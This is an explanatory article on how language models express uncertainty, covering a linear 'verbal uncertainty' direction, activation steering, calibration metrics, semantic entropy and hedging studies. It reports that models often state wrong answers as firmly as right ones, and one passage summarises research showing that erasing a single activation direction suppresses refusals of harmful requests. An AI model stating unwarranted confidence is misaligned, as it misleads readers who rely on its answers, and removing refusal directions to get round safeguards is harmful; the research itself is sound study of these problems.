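# Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature in Language Models, and Steering It to Match Internal Uncertainty

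## Activations, directions and calibration

Large language models often word a false answer as firmly as a true one. An answer's *verbal uncertainty* is the doubt its wording conveys, ranging from a flat assertion to "I don't know". A model also has an *internal uncertainty*, which can show up as disagreement among its answers when someone asks the same question many times. The two often differ, and since 2025 researchers have tried to bring them closer by editing the numbers inside a model while it runs.

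Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, asked Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, which famous piece of music the opera *The Tsar Sultan* contains. They drew ten answers with the randomness of the model's word choice turned up. One answer correctly named "Flight of the Bumblebee". Another named an aria called "Kalmusinkoy", and another credited the opera to Niccolò Jommelli, who did not write it. All three are plain statements without a hedge, and a reader who saw just one of them could not tell from the tone whether to believe it. Yet the ten answers had ten different meanings, which is as much disagreement as ten answers can show. (With the randomness almost off, the model replied that it could not verify whether the opera had a famous piece, so it was able to put the doubt into words.)

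Ji and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported that a single direction in a model's activation space controls how much the model hedges in its answers, and that this hedging only moderately matches its internal uncertainty. Shifting the activations along that direction when internal uncertainty was high cut confident wrong answers to short factual questions by about 30% on average.

Much of this is still disputed. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence a model states as a number and its actual chance of being right lie along almost unrelated directions. They interpret this as the model having usable information about its own errors but failing to report it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) ties reported confidence more closely to commitment than to correctness. It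 is also unclear whether a single direction fully captures verbal uncertainty, and how well steering carries over to other models and longer answers.

### Inside the model

A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a *vector*, a list of several thousand numbers. One can picture a vector as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, 32 of them in the smallest Llama 3.1 model. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block computes on the result. Each block adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added to the text.

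This running total is the *residual stream*. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes the vector at any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Its values at a given layer and token are the model's *activations* there. Because layers pass on information by adding to this vector, a researcher can read it at any layer and can also add something to it, and the later layers will process the sum like any other vector. Researchers often read it at the last token of a question, where the model has processed the whole question but has not yet written anything.

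The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that some properties of a text, or of what the model is about to do, correspond to directions in this space. The further a vector extends in one of these directions, the more strongly the corresponding property is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has good counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute, but it doesn't imply that any particular property corresponds to a direction, so each property has to be tested separately.

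How accurately a linear reading recovers a property can depend heavily on how the researcher defines that property. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear readings distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the stones were labelled "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a model represents a feature linearly is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. The 2025 result on hedging therefore concerns short factual questions, a handful of open models (most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards), and a measure of hedging that relies on another model's judgement.

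### Finding a direction and pushing along it

The simplest way to find a direction is the *difference in means*. This method averages the activations over questions the model answers firmly, does the same for questions it answers with hedges, and subtracts the first average from the second. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 2) for the firm group and (4, 6) for the hedged group, the difference would be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

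A new question's *projection* is how far its activation lies along this direction. We calculate it by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. A question with activation (2, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. The certain average projects to 2.2 and the uncertain average to 7.2, so this question is closer to the certain group.

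*Steering* means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, with the model's weights unchanged:

h ← h + α · v

Here h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength of the push. With α = 1, the activation (2, 2) becomes (2.6, 2.8) and its projection rises from 2.8 to 3.8. An α of 4.4 would raise the projection to the uncertain average. A negative α pushes the other way. Subtracting an activation's component along v erases the direction from it, which turns (2, 2) into (0.32, −0.24), with a projection of zero.

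Choosing α is hard in practice. If it is too small, steering may have no effect. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) warn in *In-Distribution Steering* that if it is too large, it can move activations outside their natural range and make the text incoherent. Automatic scoring can miss this. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a setting in which 98.3% of outputs were repetition loops, yet the automatic check still returned a score of 0.276.

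*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0, so steering along the second would leave the projection onto the first at exactly 2.8. Features in real models are probably not exactly perpendicular. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises the superposition hypothesis, under which a network fits more features into a limited space by giving them *almost* perpendicular directions, although the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

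A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from activations. A linear probe also defines a direction, but generally not the same one as the difference in means, because it also depends on how the points scatter within each group. Suppose the second number in the example is noisier, with a variance of 4 in each group compared with 1 for the first, and the two vary independently. The best linear separator gives the second number less weight and points along (3, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.82 with the difference in means, (3, 4). The two averages are 3.6 standard deviations apart along the separator's direction, compared with 2.9 along the difference in means.

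### Readable, causal, sole route

The claim that hedging "is a direction" can mean three things. It can mean that hedging is *readable*, so a probe can predict it from the activations. It can mean that the direction is *causal*, so pushing the activations along it changes what the model writes. Or it can mean that the direction is the *sole route*, so hedging depends on this direction and no other. These claims need different evidence, and researchers easily conflate them.

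Being able to read a property from a model's activations does not guarantee control over it, because a direction can encode a variable without driving the model's choices (*Representation Without Control*, 2026). In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), two perpendicular directions from the same layer predicted their targets equally well, but only one worked for steering.

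Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap in more detail. They built a series of directions ranging from a scatter-adjusted probe to the plain difference in means, and tested each for both detection and steering in three models. They matched the steering strengths by how much each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that no direction would look better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes ranked a random pair of examples correctly 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in means. But when used for steering, the best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as the difference in means did. For sentiment the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the property. These results are mildly reassuring about Ji and colleagues' use of a difference in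 means for hedging, although the comparison did not include hedging.

The idea that a behavior depends on a single direction predates the work on hedging. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that in 13 chat models, erasing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. That result was the template for the later work on hedging, and Ji and colleagues present theirs as the same kind of finding.

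The finding that a single direction can cause refusal still holds, but the view that all refusal depends on it is now out of date. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4–0.6 between them. Steering along any of the eleven had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. Erasing the safety direction removed the safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that had other problems, such as being incomplete or beyond the models' abilities. Other work, which *Minionese* (2026) reviews, found cones of directions that control refusal, and a separate direction for whether the model represents a request as harmful.

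There is also a general reason to expect this. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding certain directions to a steering vector barely changes the output, because the model's later layers hardly respond to them. Many different vectors therefore produce much the same behaviour, so successful steering with one of them doesn't show that it is *the* representation. Their mathematical argument holds for small pushes, but their experiments are harder to interpret. Vectors from two extraction methods, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32, gave similar scores for traits such as politeness and sentiment. When vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions give similar scores, it may be that neither changed the score much.

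Adding and subtracting the hedging direction tests whether it causes hedging, but not whether the model can also hedge by other means. Ji and colleagues compared this direction with random vectors of matched strength on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions. Steering Llama 3.1 along the hedging direction reduced confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 26.2%, while the random vectors reduced them to 35.2%. The hedging direction clearly does more, but about a third of the improvement came from simply disturbing the model.

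### Calibration and discrimination

How well a model expresses uncertainty is a separate question from where its activations represent that uncertainty, and it has two parts. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. A model can have either without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors.

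The usual measures need a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer.

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Zero is perfect, but the result depends on the choice of bins.
- The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and it reflects discrimination as well as calibration.
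- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence: AUROC, in the wording of *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), is "how often you would win that bet". A coin flip gets 0.5.

Take two imaginary models that each get seven of ten answers right.

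| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A: 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model B: 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1 |

The two models have almost equal Brier scores but fail in opposite ways. Model B is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew this pattern could read 85% as "wrong" and catch every error. Relabelling Model A's confidence would not help to identify its errors. This is why *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for self-reported confidence, which is often on the wrong scale but may still be in the right order. The scale still matters a great deal to someone who simply reads the answer and acts on it. Developers seldom publish calibration figures, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in public reports for nine recent models, including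 GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Hedges such as "I think" and "possibly" have to be converted to numbers before any of these measures apply. The distinction also limits what steering can do. In the two-dimensional example, adding the same vector to every question raises every projection by 1 and leaves their order unchanged. A model steered this way would tend to hedge more on both right and wrong answers, which may improve its average level of confidence but gives a reader no new way to tell them apart. For the hedges to be informative, the amount of steering has to vary with the question, based on an internal signal that already separates likely errors from likely successes.

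## The uncertainty a model has and the uncertainty it expresses

To make a model's hedges vary with an internal signal, researchers need to measure how doubtful its wording is on each question and how unsure it is by some measure other than its wording. Both are hard to measure, and part of the reported gap between them comes from the measurement methods.

### Scoring the wording

Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty from the listener's side. It is one minus the probability a listener would give a claim after hearing the answer:

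VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is the claim, U is the wording of the answer and C is the context, which for a short factual question is the question itself. The paper's example is a question about the 29th largest city in England. "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" make the same claim, but a listener would find it less probable after the second answer. If the plain answer left a listener 90% sure of the claim and the hesitant one left them 50% sure (invented numbers), the answers' verbal uncertainties would be 0.1 and 0.5. Verbal uncertainty doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

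Polling listeners about thousands of answers would be slow, so a second language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, acts as the judge. It reads the question and the answer and gives a *decisiveness* score from 0 to 1. Verbal uncertainty is one minus that score, averaged over several sampled answers to the same question. The judge is instructed to base its score only on the answer, look for hedges, and give 0 to any answer that dodges the question. Its instructions include four scored examples about an episode of *Criminal Minds*.

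| Answer, in outline | Decisiveness | Verbal uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I think" it is season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" it "may be" that episode | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| It is either the first or the second episode of season 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model doesn't know which episode the question means | 0 | 1 |

These examples show some problems with the scoring. The either-or answer states without hedging that the event happens in one of two episodes, yet it counts as more uncertain than an answer with three hedges in one sentence. The judge is therefore partly scoring how precise an answer is. "I don't know" makes no claim for a listener to believe or doubt, so its score of 1 is a convention. That convention has a large effect on the results because, as Ji and colleagues note, the models' original answers seldom hedged without refusing outright.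 A judge might also mark down a false answer for being false, despite its instructions.

Ji and colleagues tried two other judges, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2.5 72B. They also tried a method with no judge, which compares a numerical summary of each answer's meaning with those of stock phrases such as "Your guess is as good as mine". In Llama 3.1, all of these scores led to similar hedging directions in the middle and later layers, so the result is probably not specific to one judge. For evidence that the scores match how uncertain the answers sound to people, they rely on earlier studies that found a high correlation with human ratings.

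A question's verbal uncertainty score also depends on the prompt. To calculate it, Ji and colleagues told the model to hedge its answer if it was unsure. Models presumably hedge less in ordinary use, without that instruction.

### Counting meanings

Their measure of internal uncertainty is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. It takes three steps.

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at a *temperature* of 1. Temperature sets how random the choice of words is. Near 0 the model almost always picks its most probable next token, and at 1 it picks tokens roughly as often as the probabilities it has computed for them.
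2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other.
3. Take each group's share p of the ten answers and add up −p ln p over the groups.

Llama 3.1 gave ten answers to one of the paper's questions, about when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers. Four were statements that it could not verify this or did not know the date. Three gave a date in 1954 or 1955, one was a request to clarify which McDonald's was meant, and the other two broke off while describing the chain or its founders.

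| Group | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot verify | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| 1954 or 1955 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Which McDonald's? | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| A fast-food chain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| The founders | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.42 |

The maximum for ten answers is ln 10 = 2.30, reached when all ten differ in meaning, as they did for *The Tsar Sultan*. Dividing 1.42 by this maximum gives 0.62, which is on the same 0-to-1 scale as verbal uncertainty. Since e^1.42 is about 4.1, these answers are about as spread out as four equally common meanings would be.

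The result depends on how the answers are grouped. The dates 1954 and 1955 cannot both be right, but they were grouped together. Splitting them would raise the entropy to 1.61, or 0.70 after normalising. Ten answers is also a small sample, and about 60% of such samples would miss a meaning that the model expresses 5% of the time.

### Agreement without knowledge, and the reverse

Low entropy means that the answers agree, which also happens when the model declines to answer every time. Asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding (the Clangers), Llama 3.1 replied all ten times that it didn't know. These replies form a single group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. By this measure the model is perfectly certain, even though it never gave an answer. Ji and colleagues treat such cases as an artefact of the measure, because the wording already conveys the doubt.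 The model declined in every sample for 1.4% of questions on TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia enthusiasts, and for 31.0% on PopQA, whose questions come from entries in the Wikidata database.

A model can also be consistently wrong. When asked for a third divided by a half, Llama 3.1 took "a third" to mean 3 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. The entropy was again 0, and no measure of disagreement can detect a mistake that a model makes every time. This zero is a little suspect, though, because a length limit cut off several of the samples, and in two of those the model had already written that a third is 1/3.

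Some low-entropy "errors" have other causes. One question asked what chemists were trying to synthesise when they discovered the dye mauveine. All ten samples correctly gave quinine, but the researchers marked a separate answer, drawn at a temperature of 0.1, which was "Quinoline". For a question about the meaning of "fission", the dataset's answer key listed items such as "Split (album)", so a correct definition counted as wrong.

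High entropy can also mislead. The four printed samples for the winner of the 2013 Grand National all correctly name Auroras Encore, but they add conflicting details. Two name Daryl Jacob as the jockey and two name Ryan Mania. The entropy was 1.83, or 0.79 after normalising, which is higher than for the McDonald's question. This reasonably reflects the model's uncertainty about the race as a whole, but the question was only about the horse. After steering based on this number, the model no longer named the winner. Shorter samples would probably have avoided the problem.

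### Token probability, accuracy and contradiction

Every answer also has a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Calculating it takes less compute than drawing ten samples, but it applies only to one exact wording. If a model is equally likely to give Barack Obama's year of birth as "1961", "In 1961" or "He was born in 1961", the entropy over strings is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, while the entropy over meanings is 0. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, point out that *predictive entropy*, which uses token probabilities, can count harmless rewording as uncertainty in this way.

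Accuracy over repeated attempts is the share of samples that match an answer key. Semantic entropy needs no key, so it can be used on new questions, but it cannot replace accuracy. It was 0 both for mauveine, where all ten samples were right, and for the division problem, where none reached the right answer. On average, though, lower semantic entropy accompanies higher accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task.

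That is a useful signal, but a model that used it to decide when to decline would withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an error rate of 25% and a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring errors down to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature, it would still withhold about 28%. They conclude that a model should give uncertain answers with a hedge, which keeps the information available and warns the reader.

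They use a different measure of internal uncertainty. Their confidence in an answer is one minus the share of sampled answers that contradict it, so it applies to one particular answer, whereas semantic entropy applies to the question. The two measures can give very different values. In the McDonald's set, only the sample that gave 1954 contradicts the answer "1955", since a refusal or an unfinished sentence contradicts nothing. Read literally, the definition gives "1955" a confidence of 0.9, and so an uncertainty of 0.1, while the same ten samples have a normalised entropy of 0.62. A judge model might treat the refusals differently, but results obtained with one measure of internal uncertainty still don't automatically hold for another.

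### The gap before any intervention

Ji and colleagues calculated how strongly verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy correlate across questions before any steering. A correlation of 1 would mean that verbal uncertainty rises exactly linearly with semantic entropy, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
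| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a linear relation between the model's internal uncertainty and the uncertainty it expresses accounts for about 35% of the variation in either one on TriviaQA, 14% on NQ-Open and practically none on PopQA, based on the squared correlations. Ji and colleagues also split each measure into high and low at a threshold. One was high and the other low for 21.5% of TriviaQA questions, 35.1% of NQ-Open questions and 50.7% of PopQA questions.

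The PopQA correlation probably understates how well Llama's wording matches its internal uncertainty. Llama refused nearly a third of the questions in every sample, and these refusals have high verbal uncertainty and almost no entropy, so they lower the correlation even though they aren't confident errors. But refusals can't fully explain the low correlation, because Mistral refused only 15.4% of PopQA questions, compared with 42.8% for Llama, and its correlation was still just 0.15.

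The models' wording gave some indication of whether an answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, Llama's average verbal uncertainty was 0.50 when it was wrong and 0.16 when it was right. Mistral's averages were 0.19 and 0.04, a difference a reader would hardly have noticed.

### Wording and errors in 2026

Newer models still state most of their wrong answers firmly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions without inviting them to hedge. Each question had a complete version and one with the key name missing, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people coded the wording of the answers.

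Models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers and 88.9% of their right ones without a hedge. For wrong answers, the share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.56. Most answers had no hedge, so if we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, their wording usually gives no reason to prefer either.

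The incomplete questions are a good test because answering them requires an assumption about what the user means. The models responded to 33.7% of them with a request for clarification or a refusal to answer. Their answers to the rest were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated the assumption behind the answer.

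Some features of the study may exaggerate the problem. The raters put plain statements and weak hedges such as "likely" in the same middle category, and the study counted everything in it as unhedged. The prompt included an instruction to answer concisely, which may discourage hedging. Agreement between the raters on hedging was also low at first, at 0.498 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 1 after they re-read the definitions and scored the hedging again.

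A more basic limit is that Sadi and colleagues compared wording with correctness and did not measure internal uncertainty. The model may repeat some of its firmly worded errors every time it is asked. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" because the wording matches the model's internal state, and only better knowledge can fix them.

Current commercial systems differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right at maximum effort, it answered 59% wrongly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figure for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort is 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In both cases, the remaining questions were declined or partially answered.

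### Scoring faithfulness

Yona and colleagues use a *faithfulness* score to compare a model's wording directly with its internal state. For each claim in an answer, they take the gap between the claim's decisiveness and the model's confidence in it, then subtract the average gap from 1. For example, if an answer makes a single claim without hedging (decisiveness 1) and six of ten sampled answers contradict it (confidence 0.4), the gap is 0.6 and the faithfulness score is 0.4.

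A plain average of these scores can be misleading. A model that never hedges might have a confidence of 1 on 90 questions and 0.2 on another ten. Its average faithfulness would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, even though its wording never changes. *Conditional mean faithful generation* (cMFG) corrects for this by averaging within each band of confidence and then giving every band equal weight. This example has only two bands, so the score drops to (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. If the model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, never hedging would score about 0.5. A perfectly faithful model would score 1. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

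They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence, but this is true of only some such models. A model that is always fully decisive would score 0.5, while one that gave every answer the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. That is above the range reported for current models, even though a reader would learn nothing from its hedges. The reported scores are therefore consistent with models being far too decisive when they are unsure, but a rise in cMFG would not by itself show that a model had learned to hedge in the right places. Showing that would also require a measure of discrimination.

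### Whether the words mean the same thing

All of these scores are based on how a person would interpret hedges. A model might use "possible" consistently but differently from people, in which case its wording would hold more information than a human listener gets from it.

Duan and colleagues looked for such differences. They compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions from studies in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. "Impossible" is 0, "toss-up" 0.50 and "definite" 0.99. They then gave models a list of expressions to use and scored the hedges in the answers by these probabilities. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both old models by now, the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight pairings of model and dataset. GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC 5.6 points higher than semantic entropy on SciQ,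 a set of science questions, but did worse than chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Duan and colleagues attribute much of this unevenness to the words themselves. Models often write "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person using that word would be. When the researchers replaced the values people give these expressions with values fitted to how often the model was right when using each one, a single hedged answer predicted correctness about as well as methods that need many samples. The hedges were therefore informative, but an ordinary reader doesn't know the fitted values needed to interpret them.

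The confidence that a model's hedge indicates on one task may not be the same on another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it, measuring confidence by how often other samples contradicted the sentence. They used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

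Different hedges also had similar meanings. Within a dataset, the averages for a model's hedges typically had a standard deviation of only 8–29% of their mean. A prompt telling models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty brought these averages even closer together.

In most of these models, whether a sentence hedges at all is a fairly dependable sign of internal confidence, but the choice of hedge adds much less. Liu and Cohan ranked expressions from least to most confident, counting "no hedge" as one of them, and in 11 of the 13 models the rankings had a correlation of at least 0.68 between datasets. Without "no hedge", the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

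## Finding the direction that governs hedging

Ji and colleagues found their hedging direction by comparing questions a model answers firmly with questions it answers doubtfully. They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 10,000 training questions from each of TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA.

### From answers to a vector

The method has five steps.

1. Ask the model each question, with a prompt that requests a full answer of at most one sentence. The prompt also tells the model, if it is uncertain, to "convey this uncertainty verbally by precisely hedging this answer".
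2. Have the judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, score the answers for verbal uncertainty.
3. Rank the questions by score and keep only the two ends of the ranking. The highest-scoring questions form the uncertain group U, and the lowest-scoring ones form the certain group C.
4. Run these questions through the model and record the activation h(x) at the last token of each question x, in every layer.
5. In each layer, subtract the average activation of the certain group from that of the uncertain group, and divide the result by its length:

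d = mean of h(x) over U − mean of h(x) over C

r = d / ‖d‖

Ji and colleagues call r the *verbal uncertainty feature* (VUF). They calculate it as in the two-dimensional example, which gave (3, 4) and then (0.6, 0.8), but each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers.

This method depends on the judge's scores, and the published version of the paper includes a small human check of them. Four of its authors rated 50 answers to TriviaQA questions for decisiveness from 1 to 5. Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the judge's scores, slightly higher than the 0.73 between raters. The raters worked from nearly the same instructions as the judge, including three of its four scored examples and the rule that dodging the question earns the lowest score. The check therefore shows that the judge applies these instructions much as a person would, but it is weaker evidence that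 an ordinary reader would see the same amount of doubt in the answers.

For their experiments on reducing errors, Ji and colleagues put questions with a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9 in the uncertain group and those with at most 0.05 in the certain group. In the judge's examples, an answer with three hedges in one sentence scores only 0.4. If a question's ten answers were a mix of refusals and hedged answers like that one, at least nine would have to be refusals for the average to reach 0.9. So the uncertain group probably consists mostly of questions that the model declines to answer, and answers like "I think it's Bournemouth" fall in neither group. This makes the VUF closer to a contrast between asserting and declining than to one between asserting and hedging. A moderate push along it still produces hedged answers, which is therefore a real finding and not something built into the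 method.

The activation comes from the last token of the question, so it can reflect only what the model has computed about the question and how it will respond, not the wording of the answer.

### Choosing the layers

The method gives a separate vector for every layer. To choose which layers to use, Ji and colleagues extracted the VUF from each of the three datasets and compared the vectors layer by layer. The vectors from different datasets had high cosine similarity from the middle layers on, so the team chose layers 15 to 31 in Llama and Mistral (the last 17 of 32, counting from 0) and layers 16 to 27 in Qwen (the last 12 of 28).

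The "single direction" is therefore a set of 17 vectors in Llama, one per layer. The reported similarities compare the same layer across datasets, so they don't show whether the vector in layer 15 points the same way as the one in layer 31. This matters little for steering, but it makes "single direction" a somewhat loose description.

The steering strength α applies at each layer, so the total shift can be larger than α. A vector added to the residual stream in layer 15 is still part of the sum in layer 16, where the method adds another. If all 17 vectors were identical and the model's own blocks did not change their outputs in response, the total shift by the last layer would be 17α.

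### Two clusters in a picture

The weakest evidence for the VUF comes from two-dimensional plots of the two groups' activations. Ji and colleagues made these plots using *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The groups overlap in the early layers, but from the middle layers on they form two clusters that a straight line could separate, in all three models and on all three datasets. They say that this "strongly indicates" that the VUF is a meaningful direction.

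The plots don't seem to me to support a claim that strong, because PCA picks up any kind of variation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, treats its PCA plots as exploratory for this reason and follows them with probes.

The way the groups were selected also helps produce the clusters. If two groups of equal size have averages a distance D apart, the gap adds D²/4 to the variance along the line between them. In the two-dimensional example, D is 5, so the gap adds 6.25, while the scatter within the groups adds 2.92 along the same line, even with the noisier second number. Ji and colleagues made D as large as they could by keeping only questions with extreme scores, and PCA will tend to find a gap that large. The plots don't show where questions with middling scores would fall. They could lie between the clusters, as they should if the direction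 measures a degree of doubt, or somewhere else.

Still, the clusters show that the model represents the two kinds of question differently before it starts to answer, though not what the difference consists of or whether the model uses it.

### Pushing along the direction

To address the second of these gaps, Ji and colleagues ran a causal test. They added α times the VUF to the activations of all tokens while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, then had the judge score the new answers. A positive α raised the average verbal uncertainty and a negative α lowered it, with larger magnitudes producing larger changes. This held for every combination of model and dataset, and also when they steered answers to NQ-Open and PopQA with the vector from TriviaQA.

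A comparison with random vectors helps show whether any push of this size would disturb the model enough to make it sound unsure. The comparison comes from the experiments on reducing errors, where Ji and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B only on answers they had flagged as likely to be wrong. The table gives the average verbal uncertainty of the model's incorrect answers.

| Dataset | No steering | Random vectors | VUF |
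| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| NQ-Open | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| PopQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Random vectors reduced confident errors somewhat, but they hardly changed how doubtful the wrong answers sounded. The VUF did, although only slightly on TriviaQA.

A random vector is an easy control to pass, though, because in 4,096 dimensions it typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it is almost perpendicular to everything the model represents. A harder test would use another meaningful direction of the same strength, such as one for refusing harmful requests or recognising obscure names. If those also made the model hedge, the effect would look much less specific to the VUF.

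In one example, the paper shows how different steering strengths change a model's answer when it is asked which river bounds Manhattan Island besides the Hudson and the East River.

| Strength α | Answer, in outline |
| --- | --- |
| No steering | The other river is the Harlem River. |
| 0.14 | The model is "uncertain about the third river", but names the Harlem and adds that some consider it a strait. |
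| 0.70 | The model is "not certain about the third river", but names the Harlem. |
| 1.4 | The model is "unable to verify the name of the third river". |

The answer goes from firm to hedged, and at α = 1.4 the model withholds it. The original answer was correct, so the example also shows that steering changes the wording regardless of whether the model is right.

The output seems to move between three distinct states rather than change gradually as the push gets stronger. The hedges at 0.14 and 0.70 are nearly identical, although the second push is five times as strong, and if anything the weaker push gave the more hesitant answer. Somewhere between 0.70 and 1.4, the answer disappears.

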